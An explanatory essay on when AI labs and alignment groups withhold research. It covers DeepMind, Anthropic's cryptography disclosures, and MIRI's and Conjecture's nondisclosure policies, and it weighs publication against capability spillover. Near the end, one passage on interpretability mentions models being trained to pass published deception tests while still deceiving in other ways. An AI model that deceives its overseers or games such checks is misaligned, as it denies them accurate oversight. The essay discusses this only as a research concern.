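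Some papers were never published. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* describes two kinds: papers with sensitive information about Gemini, Google's family of models, and papers that compared Gemini unfavorably with its competitors. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that researchers also complained about the treatment of work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The Financial Times described a case in which DeepMind blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT out of concern that it would look like retaliation.

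A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers on security vulnerabilities, and said it routinely published them after giving the affected company a chance to fix the flaws. DeepMind said it remained committed to advancing AI research and that its policy changes preserved its teams' ability to publish. These replies are compatible with almost everything the scientists alleged, because a team can still be able to publish if it has to wait six months, and a company can publish most papers on vulnerabilities while blocking an awkward one.

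A 2026 reorganisation at Google raised a related worry. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), relying on a Wall Street Journal report by Erin Woo, says that Google was moving the team into its global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users. Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and make it harder for them to see what the Gemini teams were building. Two years earlier, according to Google's *Building for our AI future*, the company had moved other responsible AI teams into DeepMind so that they would be closer to where it built its models.

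The unit's researchers depend for promotion on managers whose main job is to present Google well to governments, so they can tell which findings are unwelcome even without a formal veto. Woo's report does not establish that lobbyists will now approve the unit's papers.

### Meta and Chinese labs

Meta, long the most open of the large American companies, also seems to have become stricter about publishing. The Information reported in October 2025 that papers from FAIR, Meta's long-standing research lab, now needed an additional review before publication, and that the change had upset some staff. Meta has not published the criteria for that review, so it's hard to say whether the review resembles DeepMind's.

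Even less is known about how Chinese labs review research internally. In January 2025, DeepSeek published an account of how it trained its R1 reasoning model. A fuller, peer-reviewed version, which included safety tests, appeared in *Nature* that September. DeepSeek disclosed more than OpenAI had about its own reasoning models. But these publications don't show whether DeepSeek withheld other papers, or whether company managers or the Chinese government influenced what it published.

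### How one review can serve three purposes

None of these companies is known to run separate reviews for hazard, competition and reputation, and most of the reported decisions could be explained by more than one of these concerns. The table lists possible reasons for four of the decisions, whether or not anyone has reported that those reasons played a part.

| What the lab held back | Hazard | Commercial advantage | Reputation |
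|---|---|---|---|
| Details of GPT-4 | Others could build equally powerful models with less care | Competitors could copy the methods | Details of the training data could attract criticism |
| "Strategic" DeepMind papers, for six months | Dangerous capabilities would spread more slowly | Google would get a head start | Weak results would appear after a newer model had replaced the old one |
| DeepMind's paper on ChatGPT's flaws | Attackers could use the flaws before OpenAI fixed them | OpenAI might publish flaws in Google's products in return | Google would seem to be attacking a rival |
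| OpenAI's economic research | Premature forecasts could mislead governments | Bad news about jobs could lead to regulation | AI would look harmful |

The way a lab withholds a paper sometimes suggests its motive. A security researcher who finds a flaw is supposed to delay publication until somebody has had a fair chance to repair it. A standard six-month delay for anything "strategic" isn't tied to a repair, but it is about as long as a useful lead lasts in this industry. That length and the word "strategic" both suggest that the lab may be protecting its lead over competitors. This is guesswork, though, and a reviewer worried about capability spillover might also have chosen six months.

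A lab's motive for withholding capabilities research may not matter much. If DeepMind withholds an advance as important as the transformer to stay ahead of OpenAI, it also prevents the spillover that would worry a cautious safety researcher. Commercial secrecy and differential development are both reasons to withhold the method in this case, at least until the company builds it into a product.

The balance test and concern for a company's reputation conflict over negative findings. A paper showing that a company's own model deceives its users, or is less safe than a competitor's, is valuable safety research with little or no spillover. It would do well on the balance test, but a reviewer concerned with reputation would want to stop it. If a review mixes the two grounds, reviewers are likely to be strictest with some of the work that is safest to release.

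Nobody has published a count of papers submitted, delayed and refused at any of these labs, so how often this happens is unknown. The available evidence is also skewed. Reporters hear from researchers who are angry about a decision, and researchers are more likely to be angry when they think the company is protecting its image. Those who agree that a result is dangerous have good reason not to leak it. News reports therefore tend to overstate how often labs withhold research for reputational or commercial reasons, and to understate how often they withhold it because it is dangerous. Company statements have the opposite bias, because danger is the most respectable reason for secrecy, but averaging the two would not produce a reliable estimate.

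### Outside experts and the cryptography results of 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic brought outsiders into such a decision before it published. The results were about cryptography and came from capability tests of unreleased Claude models. Although this was not safety research, the company had to decide whether the findings would help defenders or attackers more, as a lab with a dangerous safety paper would.

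The findings concerned lattice cryptography, which protects data with mathematical problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Two American encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on it to resist future quantum computers. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on November 16. Anthropic published four papers on November 30. One described a new quantum attack on the kind of problem behind the two standards. The other three supported the security of lattice systems, according to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026).

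Several of the early readers belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel that advises on how to disclose breaks in encryption systems and notify the people affected. CIRG has 21 members, most of them at universities, who serve in a personal capacity. On the day of publication, the panel released its own verdict, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Anthropic had also supplied its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so the experts could help most by judging how dangerous the attack was.

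They found that the attack was far from usable. Its advantage appears as the size of each structured component in the encryption grows. ML-KEM and ML-DSA fix that size at 256 and gain strength by adding more components, so they never reach the sizes at which the attack would have an advantage. With help from AI models, the panel estimated that breaking even the weakest versions of the standards would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations. Older attacks need vastly less computation, and even those are far from practical. CIRG expected others to improve the new attack but could not say whether the improvements would ever threaten real systems. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards and to choose the highest security level they could support.

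This gave the public an assessment of the hazard by named experts who don't work for the lab, which is missing from every case described above. But Anthropic chose who saw the drafts. In its statement, CIRG assesses the attack and advises users, but doesn't say whether the company should have published. Nothing in the statement indicates that the panel could have stopped the release.

The two weeks of private review also allowed rumours to spread, including false claims that somebody had broken RSA, an older and very widely used encryption system. ABC News' *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption* (2026) reports that a placeholder on CIRG's website for a "forthcoming statement" added to the speculation. Walsh (2026), in *Anthropic's AI encryption scare was a PR stunt. It didn't break anything*, complained that security professionals had wasted time on the rumours and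 accused the labs' employees of spreading alarm deliberately. Anthropic had celebrated its stock market listing on November 19, three days after it sent out the drafts. No evidence connects the listing with the timing of the papers, but an outsider with Walsh's suspicions couldn't rule out a connection, even though a panel of experts had assessed how dangerous the attack was.

Anthropic had handled an earlier result in much the same way. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. According to the industry newsletter qtonicquantum, the company had told HAWK's designers in June and coordinated the release with them, and the designers withdrew the scheme 17 hours after the attack became public. HAWK was only a candidate standard, and no system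 in use depended on it.

The third case turned out differently. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly reported the findings to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They say the weaknesses do not affect the new post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers and pose no immediate threat to the public.

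The three cases suggest a criterion that neither company has stated. Anthropic published when no system in use was at practical risk, and withheld its findings when people still relied on the vulnerable mathematics. If this is the rule, it is a sensible one, and concern about harm explains it better than commercial or reputational motives do, because disclosing a weakness in full would have earned either company at least as much credit as hinting at it.

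It also implies a date for reviewing the decision. The danger will fall as organisations replace the vulnerable systems, and both companies plan to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027, although the rest of the internet may take much longer. They have not said when, or whether, they will publish the details. CIRG published an assessment of the lattice attack, but no independent panel has done so for these findings, so for now the public has to take the word of the two companies and the US government that secrecy is justified.

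## Why did some alignment nonprofits and start-ups keep results private by default?

Frontier labs mostly keep their publication criteria private. Two much smaller groups published theirs, though they kept much of their research private. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, announced its policy in November 2018, and Conjecture, a company working on alignment, published one in July 2022. Both feared that research into controlling AI would help somebody build more powerful AI sooner.

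### MIRI's five reasons

MIRI applied its "nondisclosed-by-default" policy to most of its research. According to Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, MIRI would usually release a result because staff expected a specific safety benefit from it, so it was not normally enough for a result to be harmless.

MIRI's research helps explain the policy. MIRI was working on what it called deconfusion, which means finding concepts clear enough that people can think about a subject without talking nonsense. Soares's example is infinity, which confused even the best mathematicians of 1700 when they asked what happens if you subtract it from both sides of an equation. A student today can avoid that confusion by learning concepts that later mathematicians worked out. MIRI hoped to do the same for ideas such as "aiming" an AI system at a task. In its newest projects, which began in 2017, MIRI also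 looked for an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks through many small adjustments. It thought systems built on other foundations might be easier to understand and align.

Soares gave five reasons for keeping such work private:

- MIRI was in a hurry to reduce existential risk.
- Half-finished thoughts are of little use to outsiders. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes on electricity and magnetism, and most scientists could safely wait until James Clerk Maxwell had condensed them into a few equations.
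- Researchers make faster progress if they don't have to write up their intuitions and defend them to a wide audience.
- Deconfusion might lead to advances in capabilities, and researchers think more freely when they don't have to worry about that.
- Even when such a worry turns out to be silly, it is better to examine it before telling the world than before telling a colleague.

The first three reasons would apply even if none of the results were dangerous. MIRI's policy was therefore a way to save time as well as a screen for hazards.

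### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

To explain the worry about capabilities, Soares compared two ideas from mathematics. One is interval arithmetic. Computers store most numbers only approximately, and the errors can build up over a long calculation. Interval arithmetic tracks these errors by replacing each number with a lower and an upper bound. For example, if a number lies between 3.9 and 4.1, its square root lies between about 1.97 and 2.03. Unlike ordinary arithmetic, the method guarantees that the true answer lies within the bounds, but it takes extra work, so nobody could use it to make a computer faster. If MIRI's insights turned out to be like this, MIRI would want to spread them as widely as possible.

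The other idea is probability theory. Probability theory and statistics were central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still use them to understand their algorithms. But probability theory alone is not enough to distinguish pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, and a programmer can build a system that does so without thinking much about probability. If MIRI's insights were useful in the same indirect way, publishing them might eventually help people build powerful AI that nobody knew how to control.

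The balance test could not have distinguished these two ideas when they were new, because neither would have changed a capability score. Soares did not claim he could distinguish them either. In deconfusion research, it is especially hard to predict which other ideas an insight will lead to, so MIRI chose to wait before publishing, possibly for a very long time.

This argument depends on how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks, will arrive. If existing methods were already close to AGI, new foundations would have little time to influence capabilities research, and most of their effect would come from helping align the systems people were already building. Many MIRI staff considered this plausible in 2018, but the staff disagreed among themselves, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near. Five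 years later, the median forecast in a poll of most of MIRI's researchers was that AGI would arrive in nine years. By Soares's reasoning, shorter forecasts weaken the case for keeping such foundations secret.

Soares expected that MIRI would be better able to judge its results later. But that requires somebody to explore their uses, which a small group working on a different problem may never do.

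### Thinking without an audience

MIRI's more unusual argument was that secrecy helps researchers come up with ideas. Its researchers knew that an alignment insight might also advance capabilities, and many of them, including Soares, noticed that they shied away from insights whose consequences they had not yet thought through. If researchers only let themselves think of ideas that are certainly safe to share, they miss those that are only probably safe, which may include most of the deep ones.

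MIRI tried closed retreats and closed rooms, where everyone understood that no idea could be shared outside without a long and irritating process. Researchers reported that they thought more freely and brainstormed more widely there. This is believable, and one reader who worked on biosecurity recognised the same difficulty of keeping what one thinks separate from what one says. But the evidence is weak, because it consists of participants' own impressions, with no comparison to similar retreats where people could discuss the results afterwards. MIRI observed in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that small research retreats in general seem to produce unusually productive conversations, and presumed that much of this came from their novelty and limited length. The benefits may therefore have come more from the retreat format than from the secrecy.

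Even if the effect is real, it is a clearer argument for keeping research private while it is under way than for keeping the results private. A group could let its members talk freely for months, then review their findings and publish everything that passed. Members still would not have to judge an idea before mentioning it to a colleague.

The best reply is that people who expect to publish will still feel pressure to call a result safe. In a comment on Hubinger's *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, a defender of the policy argued that incentives in machine learning favour publication so strongly that many researchers conclude on too little evidence that a result is obviously safe. On this account, MIRI's policy was meant to spare researchers from deciding prematurely, not to overrule their considered decisions. If everyone working on a project thought it should obviously be public, it should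 be published without any bureaucracy.

MIRI made an exception to its private default for Evan Hubinger, who joined after an internship at OpenAI to study how trained systems come to pursue goals of their own. Hubinger and MIRI agreed that this research would be public by default. Hubinger still intended to check results for possible harm before publishing, but now needed a reason to withhold a result rather than a reason to publish it. MIRI was therefore using two of the four kinds of screen at once.

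### The costs MIRI expected, and what happened

Soares expected the policy to have major drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, do less to speed up other people's work, and get less scientific feedback from outside. Donors would have less information when deciding whether to support it. Keeping secrets would also create social difficulties and administrative work. MIRI planned to offset some of the damage to recruitment and was not very worried about doing less to speed up others' work, but it expected to bear most of the other drawbacks in full. It still predicted that the policy would significantly speed up its research overall.

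Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI as the first prominent AI research organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the move seemed useful, if only because it would produce data about the consequences.

Two years later, in December 2020, MIRI announced that the private project that had most excited Soares had "largely failed". Neither Soares nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. One reason was that the work was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might come. Soares could not say whether the team had carried out the project badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong.

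We can't tell from Clark's data point whether MIRI's project failed because of secrecy or because of the project itself, since no second team tried the same thing openly. Secrecy may have been to blame, since MIRI had adopted it to go faster and then gave up partly because the work was going too slowly. But MIRI had described the project as speculative from the start, and most attempts to replace the foundations of a successful technology would probably fail in public too.

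MIRI published some of its other work in the meantime. In 2020 its researchers published Cartesian frames, a way of describing an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. They also published work on infra-Bayesianism, which deals with reasoning when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis the reasoner has considered. MIRI warned that its public work was generally unrepresentative of its research as a whole, so readers could not use these papers to estimate the quality of the work it withheld.

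The announcement of the failure described the private project's aim but gave no technical details. This was a natural result of the default, because MIRI released a result only if someone there expected a specific safety benefit, and few people will push to publish an approach they have just abandoned. Yet other researchers might learn from a failed attempt how to avoid the same mistakes or repair them. MIRI did have one reason to withhold the details, since several staff members, including Soares, still had some hope that the theory could work.

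### Conjecture's three levels

Conjecture started in 2022 under Connor Leahy, who had earlier co-founded EleutherAI, a group known for building large language models and giving them away. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) set out who could tell what to whom, whereas MIRI had mainly explained why it kept results private.

The policy covered only information that could directly help to advance AGI capabilities. It explicitly excluded public relations and reputational hazards, which is a cleaner separation than any frontier lab has announced. It gave five examples of presumptive infohazards, meaning information that staff should treat as hazardous unless they had grounds to think otherwise:

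1. code that trains neural networks faster;
2. a new technique for doing so;
3. a new and specific theory that leads to such techniques;
4. the fact that Conjecture has used a technique from the existing literature to train networks faster;
5. the fact that Conjecture is interested in using one.

The last two are what Bostrom calls attention hazards, because they would point a competitor to one technique among the many already published.

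Conjecture published its rules, which is some evidence of good faith. But all five examples could also be trade secrets, and the rules did not require anyone to ask whether safety or profit came first.

Conjecture sorted information into three levels. *Secret* information could be shared only with named people, who could include outsiders. *Private* information could be shared only within one or more groups, such as the whole company or a friendly research organisation. *Public* information could be shared with everyone. Staff were to use the private level sparingly, because it is unclear exactly who belongs to a loosely defined group. Where possible, they applied the levels to whole projects or collections of code, because individual ideas are much harder to track. This meant hiding some harmless material too.

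Every secret or private project had an access document listing who knew about it and which details they could discuss more freely. Conjecture recognised that the list was a minor security risk. An infohazard coordinator, initially Leahy, had access to everything, settled doubtful cases, and kept an overall picture of what the company was and was not working on.

Anyone could ask the coordinator to start a project as a secret, and the coordinator had to accept unless there was a good argument against it. Staff were to start any technical or conceptual project as a secret if it could conceivably advance capabilities.

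Loosening the restrictions on a project was much harder. To move it from secret to private, every member and the coordinator had to agree. To make it public, every member had to agree again, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders had to approve. Conjecture was considering several well-known alignment researchers for this outside role, including Yudkowsky and Hubinger, but had not yet confirmed anyone when it posted the policy.

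Conjecture's penalty for deliberate leaks was immediate dismissal, even for senior leaders. The coordinator judged whether a leak was deliberate, and the next person in the line of succession would judge the coordinator. Conjecture promised leniency for honest mistakes, since people who fear for their jobs will hide them. It also asked staff to acknowledge the policy if anyone asked directly, although it advised that changing the subject was usually good practice.

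### The arithmetic of leaks

In the version of the policy that Conjecture posted on an online forum, it justified the division into separate projects with a short calculation. If each of *n* people keeps a secret with probability *p*, and they behave independently, the chance that all of them keep it is

*p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

Conjecture worked this out for 30 people. The same formula gives the figures for a project with five:

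| Chance that each person keeps the secret | All 5 keep it | All 30 keep it |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 4% |

Conjecture concluded that a secret shared with the whole company would leak. Even if each employee were 99% reliable, which is a generous assumption, the secret would get out about a quarter of the time.

Dividing the company into small groups limits what a leak gives away, but does not make a leak less likely. Suppose that 30 people work on six secret projects, five to a project, and that each person knows one secret and keeps it with probability 95%. Any particular secret now has a 77% chance of surviving, up from 21% when all 30 people knew it. But the chance that all six survive is still 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or 21%, because the company still depends on the discretion of 30 people. Each leak now exposes one project instead of all six, unless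 it comes from the coordinator, who knows them all.

The percentages were illustrative, and the assumption of independence is doubtful. Colleagues share friends and go to the same parties, so leaks may tend to happen together, which would make the chance that nobody leaks higher than the formula predicts. But a single person with a 50% chance of talking limits the chance of keeping the secret to 50% at best, however careful the others are. The risk also grows with time, as Conjecture noted. If each person has a 95% chance of staying quiet for a year, five people have only a 28% chance of keeping a secret for five years.

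Conjecture also considered why employees might reveal secrets. Many of its staff were young immigrants who socialized mostly at work, where people talked largely about their projects. Someone who can't discuss the main thing on their mind may become stressed or lonely, and is then more likely to reveal something by accident. The company considered not assigning anyone to a secret project alone, or letting a trusted friend know a project's outline but not its details. It did not guarantee either measure. It also wanted to avoid hiring people who had difficulty keeping secrets.

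The same arithmetic makes release less likely. If each member of a five-person project independently has a 90% chance of agreeing to publish, all five will agree only 59% of the time. With ten members the figure is 35%. As one reader noticed, Conjecture's rules made secrecy harder to lift as more people learned the secret, even though secrets known to large groups are the most likely to leak anyway.

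### Can anyone judge hidden work?

The most common objection to MIRI's policy came from people considering donations. One annual review of AI safety charities pointed out that danger is only one possible reason for not publishing. The researchers might enjoy believing they had exciting secrets, or might be doing something wrong and hoping not to get caught. They might also have produced nothing worth publishing, since clever, isolated teams have spent years on pointless work before.

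One of MIRI's supporters replied that outsiders had barely checked its research even when it was public. Most academics and companies ignored it, and the few independent researchers who engaged with it were already sceptical. Donors like this one had always judged MIRI by how well they thought its leaders reasoned. That fairly describes how some people gave, but it is a better argument for MIRI's honesty than for its competence. If hardly anyone could judge the public work, the remedy was surely to explain it better, and the supporter did want MIRI to write up a few clear results.

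MIRI's frank account of its failure counts against the more sinister explanations for its secrecy. An organisation that was hiding misconduct, or that valued secrecy for its own sake, would have had good reason to keep reporting steady progress. Still, donors had to wait for MIRI to tell them, because they had no independent way of finding out a year earlier.

Secrecy evidently didn't stop large donors from giving to MIRI, despite predictions that it would damage funding. In 2020, while most of its research was private, MIRI received $4.38 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others, and it did not need a formal fundraiser that winter. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that its first fundraiser in six years, held in December 2025, raised $3.4 million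 towards a target of $6 million. By then MIRI had long since turned to public campaigning. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz soon gave a further $10 million, which covered the shortfall. But people discussing the charity review recalled that Open Philanthropy had thought poorly of MIRI's research until it saw a published paper on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. If so, MIRI was partly relying on a reputation it had earned by publishing, and a new group with the same policy could not expect such patience from donors.

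### Uncorrected errors and repeated work

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. Soares admitted in 2018 that MIRI would get less outside feedback, and in 2020 could not say whether the project's theory was flawed. Outside readers might have helped answer that question, though they might equally have misunderstood the work, as Soares said readers of MIRI's earlier papers often had. MIRI could have reduced the risk by showing its results to a few sympathetic experts, and its policy allowed it to share findings with selected groups.

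At Conjecture, the danger was greatest for the coordinator. A reader from Lightcone, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the coordinator might be the only person who knew all the company's secrets, and would then have nobody to discuss its overall strategy with. The reader suggested telling a second person everything. This would only slightly raise the risk of a leak. If each person is 95% likely to keep a secret, adding a sixth person to a group of five lowers the chance that it stays secret from 77% to 74%.

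The same reader expected the approval process to be slow, because outside advisers tend to take months over what should take days. One suggestion was to have the advisers promise an answer within a month. Another was to let one person decide, subject to a veto by any sufficiently large group of colleagues. Either change would probably have improved the policy, since a rule for releasing harmless work is of little use if it is too slow for people to follow.

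Others may also waste time repeating hidden work. Soares reported solving the original version of the tiling agents problem, the problem of how a reasoning system can trust a successor as capable as itself, but was in no hurry to write up the solution. A reader planning a dissertation on how to limit an AI system's impact worried about spending years rediscovering what MIRI already knew. Soares accepted that this could happen, and that the risk grew the longer MIRI waited. Some repetition is useful because an independent team may notice a flaw that the first one missed. But the two teams have to compare results eventually, and the second may not know the first exists.

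Privacy also hurts students who might join the field in five years, because they learn by reading what it produces now. If the best work is private, the field looks emptier than it is. Those who do join may find it hard to speak freely. In another comment on Hubinger's post, a reader advised people looking for alignment jobs not to accept secrets lightly, because a person who holds one must watch every conversation in case it slips out, and often can't explain the true reasons for their beliefs. Many people then find it easier to stop taking part in public discussion, so others lose their views on subjects that were never secret.

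### How to recognise a hazard

Both policies had a more basic gap. A reader complained that Conjecture's document described how to handle infohazards but barely helped anyone decide whether an idea was one. At the start of each project, the coordinator and the project leader were to discuss what information the project covered, where it already existed, who knew it, who should know it, and which level to assign. These are sensible questions, but none covers how much the work might advance capabilities, or how that compares with the possible benefit to safety.

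The five examples help only with clear cases, and all are about training networks faster. A discovery that made models reason better without speeding up their training would have fallen under the catch-all rule about anything that could conceivably advance capabilities. Read literally, that rule covers most research on how AI systems work. Conjecture saw this and told staff they could discuss an idea without treating it as secret if it would help alignment and had only a very small chance of raising capabilities. It did not say how small the chance had to be, so two employees could follow the policy carefully and still disagree about whether to treat the same idea as secret.

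MIRI offered even less guidance of this kind, but it also needed less, because keeping results private by default contains hazards even if nobody recognises them. People still have to recognise hazards when somebody proposes a release. The interval arithmetic analogy is not much help then, because people can't tell in advance which kind of insight they have.

In one online discussion, an alignment researcher asked for shared guidelines on AI infohazards. Another participant answered that the alignment community shouldn't write them without the wider machine learning community, whose work they would affect. The researcher replied that the wider community was the very group the results needed to be kept from. People would find it hard to agree on a common test for dangerous research if they can't agree on whom it endangers or who is likely to misuse it.

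### When the organisation changes course

In 2023 MIRI began prioritizing policy and public communication over research because it had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. By the end of 2025, according to MIRI (2025), it had a communications team of about seven, including Soares and Yudkowsky, and a second team working on how governments could halt the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. It also supported a small amount of technical alignment research. Its main products that year included a bestselling book, a long online supplement and a draft international agreement. These are useful only if people read them, so nondisclosure no longer suits most of MIRI's work. MIRI did not mention releasing the private research in its 2020 announcement or its 2025 account of its work.

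In March 2026 Leahy announced that the Conjecture project was ending and moved to ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Conjecture had published its policy partly so that others could hold it to account, but the policy did not require public reports on its use, and it is unclear how closely staff followed it. One reader had asked for an update after six months, but noted that an honest one might itself leak something.

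Conjecture's rules also don't cover what happens to secrets if the company closes. Making a secret project public required the consent of every member, the coordinator and most of the outside advisers, and after a company disperses, nobody is responsible for collecting that consent. The rules set no date on which a secret expires, even though other researchers may since have discovered and published some of what Conjecture's staff agreed to protect in 2022.

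## What is the case for publishing by default and recording each exception?

When results are withheld by default, one can stay hidden because nobody gets round to releasing it. Publishing by default means that anyone who wants to withhold a result has to make the case for doing so and leave a record that outsiders can question.

### What computer security learned about secrecy

The argument for openness is strongest in computer security, where people have long disagreed about whether hiding how a system works makes it safer. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces the modern argument for openness to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it.

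Hall and colleagues accept that secrecy can help a little, since attackers must first work out what they are attacking, but it becomes a problem when designers depend on it. A flaw exists whether or not anyone has described it, and fewer well-intentioned people look for flaws in a secret design. Publishing a flaw pushes the designers to fix it and teaches others not to copy it. For this reason, the US standards agency requires competitors to publish their full designs when it chooses new encryption standards.

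Demonstrations can also persuade people when warnings don't. Companies and public bodies once released supposedly anonymous records of people's web searches, film viewing and census answers. Experts had voiced doubts, but Hall and colleagues credit researchers with changing this practice by publishing working attacks that identified people in the data. These releases also show why careless publication is risky, because nobody could take the records back.

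In AI safety, the equivalent of such an attack is a paper showing that a trusted safety method fails. If its authors keep it private, other developers go on relying on the method, and their users face a risk they don't know about. A hostile developer may find the weakness anyway, so secrecy may mostly hide it from people who would fix it.

This argument depends on readers checking what they read. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is very small, but published alignment research evidently gets much less checking than the comparison with security suggests. Even fewer people could check private research.

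### Who gains more from a paper?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned AI researchers against adopting the security argument wholesale. During the GPT-2 debate, two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and released it to show that OpenAI's partial release was futile. One of them pointed out that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month. But that delay is useful because software companies can usually fix a flaw within a month.

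In Shevlane and Dafoe's model, publication makes attackers better at doing harm and defenders better at preventing it, and the effect on security depends on which gain is larger. An attacker gains little from a paper if they would have discovered its contents themselves or heard them from other attackers. They also gain little if they can't understand the paper or lack the other skills and equipment an attack needs. The attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", able to use the result but not to discover it.

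The gain from publishing a result is the chance that a group can use it, multiplied by the chance that the group would not have found it by itself.

| Invented group | Can use the paper | Would have found the result anyway | Gain from publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 5% | 0% | 5 points |
| Criminal gang | 60% | 10% | 54 points |
| State agency | 95% | 90% | 9.5 points |

Adding code might raise the amateurs' chance of using the result from 5% to 50%, while barely helping the state agency, which could write its own. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore advise researchers to consider each part of a release separately. Code helps less skilled people most, scientific insight helps experts most, and a trained model helps those who can't afford to train one. AI systems that write code have since made it easier to turn a paper into a working program, so leaving out the code now protects less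 than it did in 2020.

Researchers often justify publishing by arguing that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument from the decision and have researchers ask what they would want the whole field to do. That rule is sensible if many labs follow it, but a lab that follows it alone may lose the credit for a discovery without preventing anything.

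How much publication helps defenders also depends on how many people would work on a remedy, whether a good one exists, and how easily it can spread. All three favor publishing software flaws, since a company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user over the internet. The case is weaker for locks. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the system in each building. The case is weaker still for nuclear engineering, because a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone defend against a nuclear weapon.

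Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often more like the locks. For example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising others by voice, which nobody can patch. A detector might help, but telephone companies would have to monitor calls to use it, and attackers can train their systems to evade detectors. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and does so more often than publishing computer security research.

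The analysis deliberately leaves out the other benefits of open science, so it doesn't establish that research in those cases should go unpublished. Its factors also favour publication for some safety research. For example, if a paper exposes a weakness in a model that people use through its developer's website, the developer may be able to fix the weakness for everyone at once. But if people have downloaded the model, the developer can't make them update it, so attackers can use the paper for longer.

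Capability spillover fits the model less well, because a company that uses a safety paper to build a stronger product is not attacking anyone. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest extending their questions to people who use research carelessly. The defenders would then be the researchers trying to make the stronger product safe.

### Interpretability research, case by case

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a neural network's internal parts to work out how it produces its answers. It might let people detect deception, but engineers who understand a network may also be able to improve it. According to a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, Hobbhahn and Chan wrote *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (2023) partly because of worries that such research had contributed to a more capable design called H3.

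Hobbhahn and Chan see several benefits in publishing. Alignment probably needs many people, including newcomers who have no access to private documents. Publications also help researchers get jobs and grants, and authors take more care when they expect outside readers. But they also see risks in publishing interpretability research, which can suggest improvements to models directly, inspire others to look for them, or help engineers test changes faster. Publishing tests for deception is also risky because developers might train models to pass those particular tests and still miss other kinds of deception, so Hobbhahn and Chan would keep some tests in reserve.

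They recommend weighing alignment against capabilities, much as the balance test does, and they sort common kinds of work by risk:

- More evidence for an earlier finding, such as another example of a known mechanism, carries very little risk.
- Methods that only detect what a network represents seem less risky than most, because they rarely change how people build networks.
- Basic insights into how networks work carry the most risk, because they could lead to new designs or training methods.

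Researchers should share work widely if it has little potential to advance capabilities, and should first show riskier work to a few trusted people. They can post work that falls in between on a forum where many readers care about alignment, before deciding on a public preprint or a conference paper. Anyone unsure should ask a more senior colleague. Beginners without a mentor shouldn't worry much, because their first project is very unlikely to do serious harm.

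Hobbhahn and Chan advise starting from caution rather than publishing by default, because nobody can unpublish a result. They also warn against inferring too much from a record of harmless publications. A few discoveries probably account for most of the harm and most of the benefit, so five harmless minor papers are little evidence that a major one will be safe. They suspect that interpretability had done little to advance capabilities mainly because it was not yet good enough to do much for alignment either.

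Researchers they consulted disagreed about how far the two effects can be separated. One thought that anyone who understood a network deeply enough to align it would also see how to improve it. Nate Soares of MIRI wanted a large community that shared its findings internally but not with the rest of the world. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, put more weight on choosing good projects, because he thought research that would do harm if published is usually not worth doing. He would still ask whether a result directly helps capabilities researchers without improving anyone's understanding of models.

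The best argument for openness in the comments was that interpretability may depend more on good tools than on a single insight. Tools improve when thousands of people use them, report problems and make small fixes. One commenter preferred a future in which capabilities were six months further ahead but everyone could easily inspect their models. Another replied that people can understand every component of a powerful system and still not understand the system. If that is right, better tools may not improve safety enough to justify speeding up capabilities by six months.

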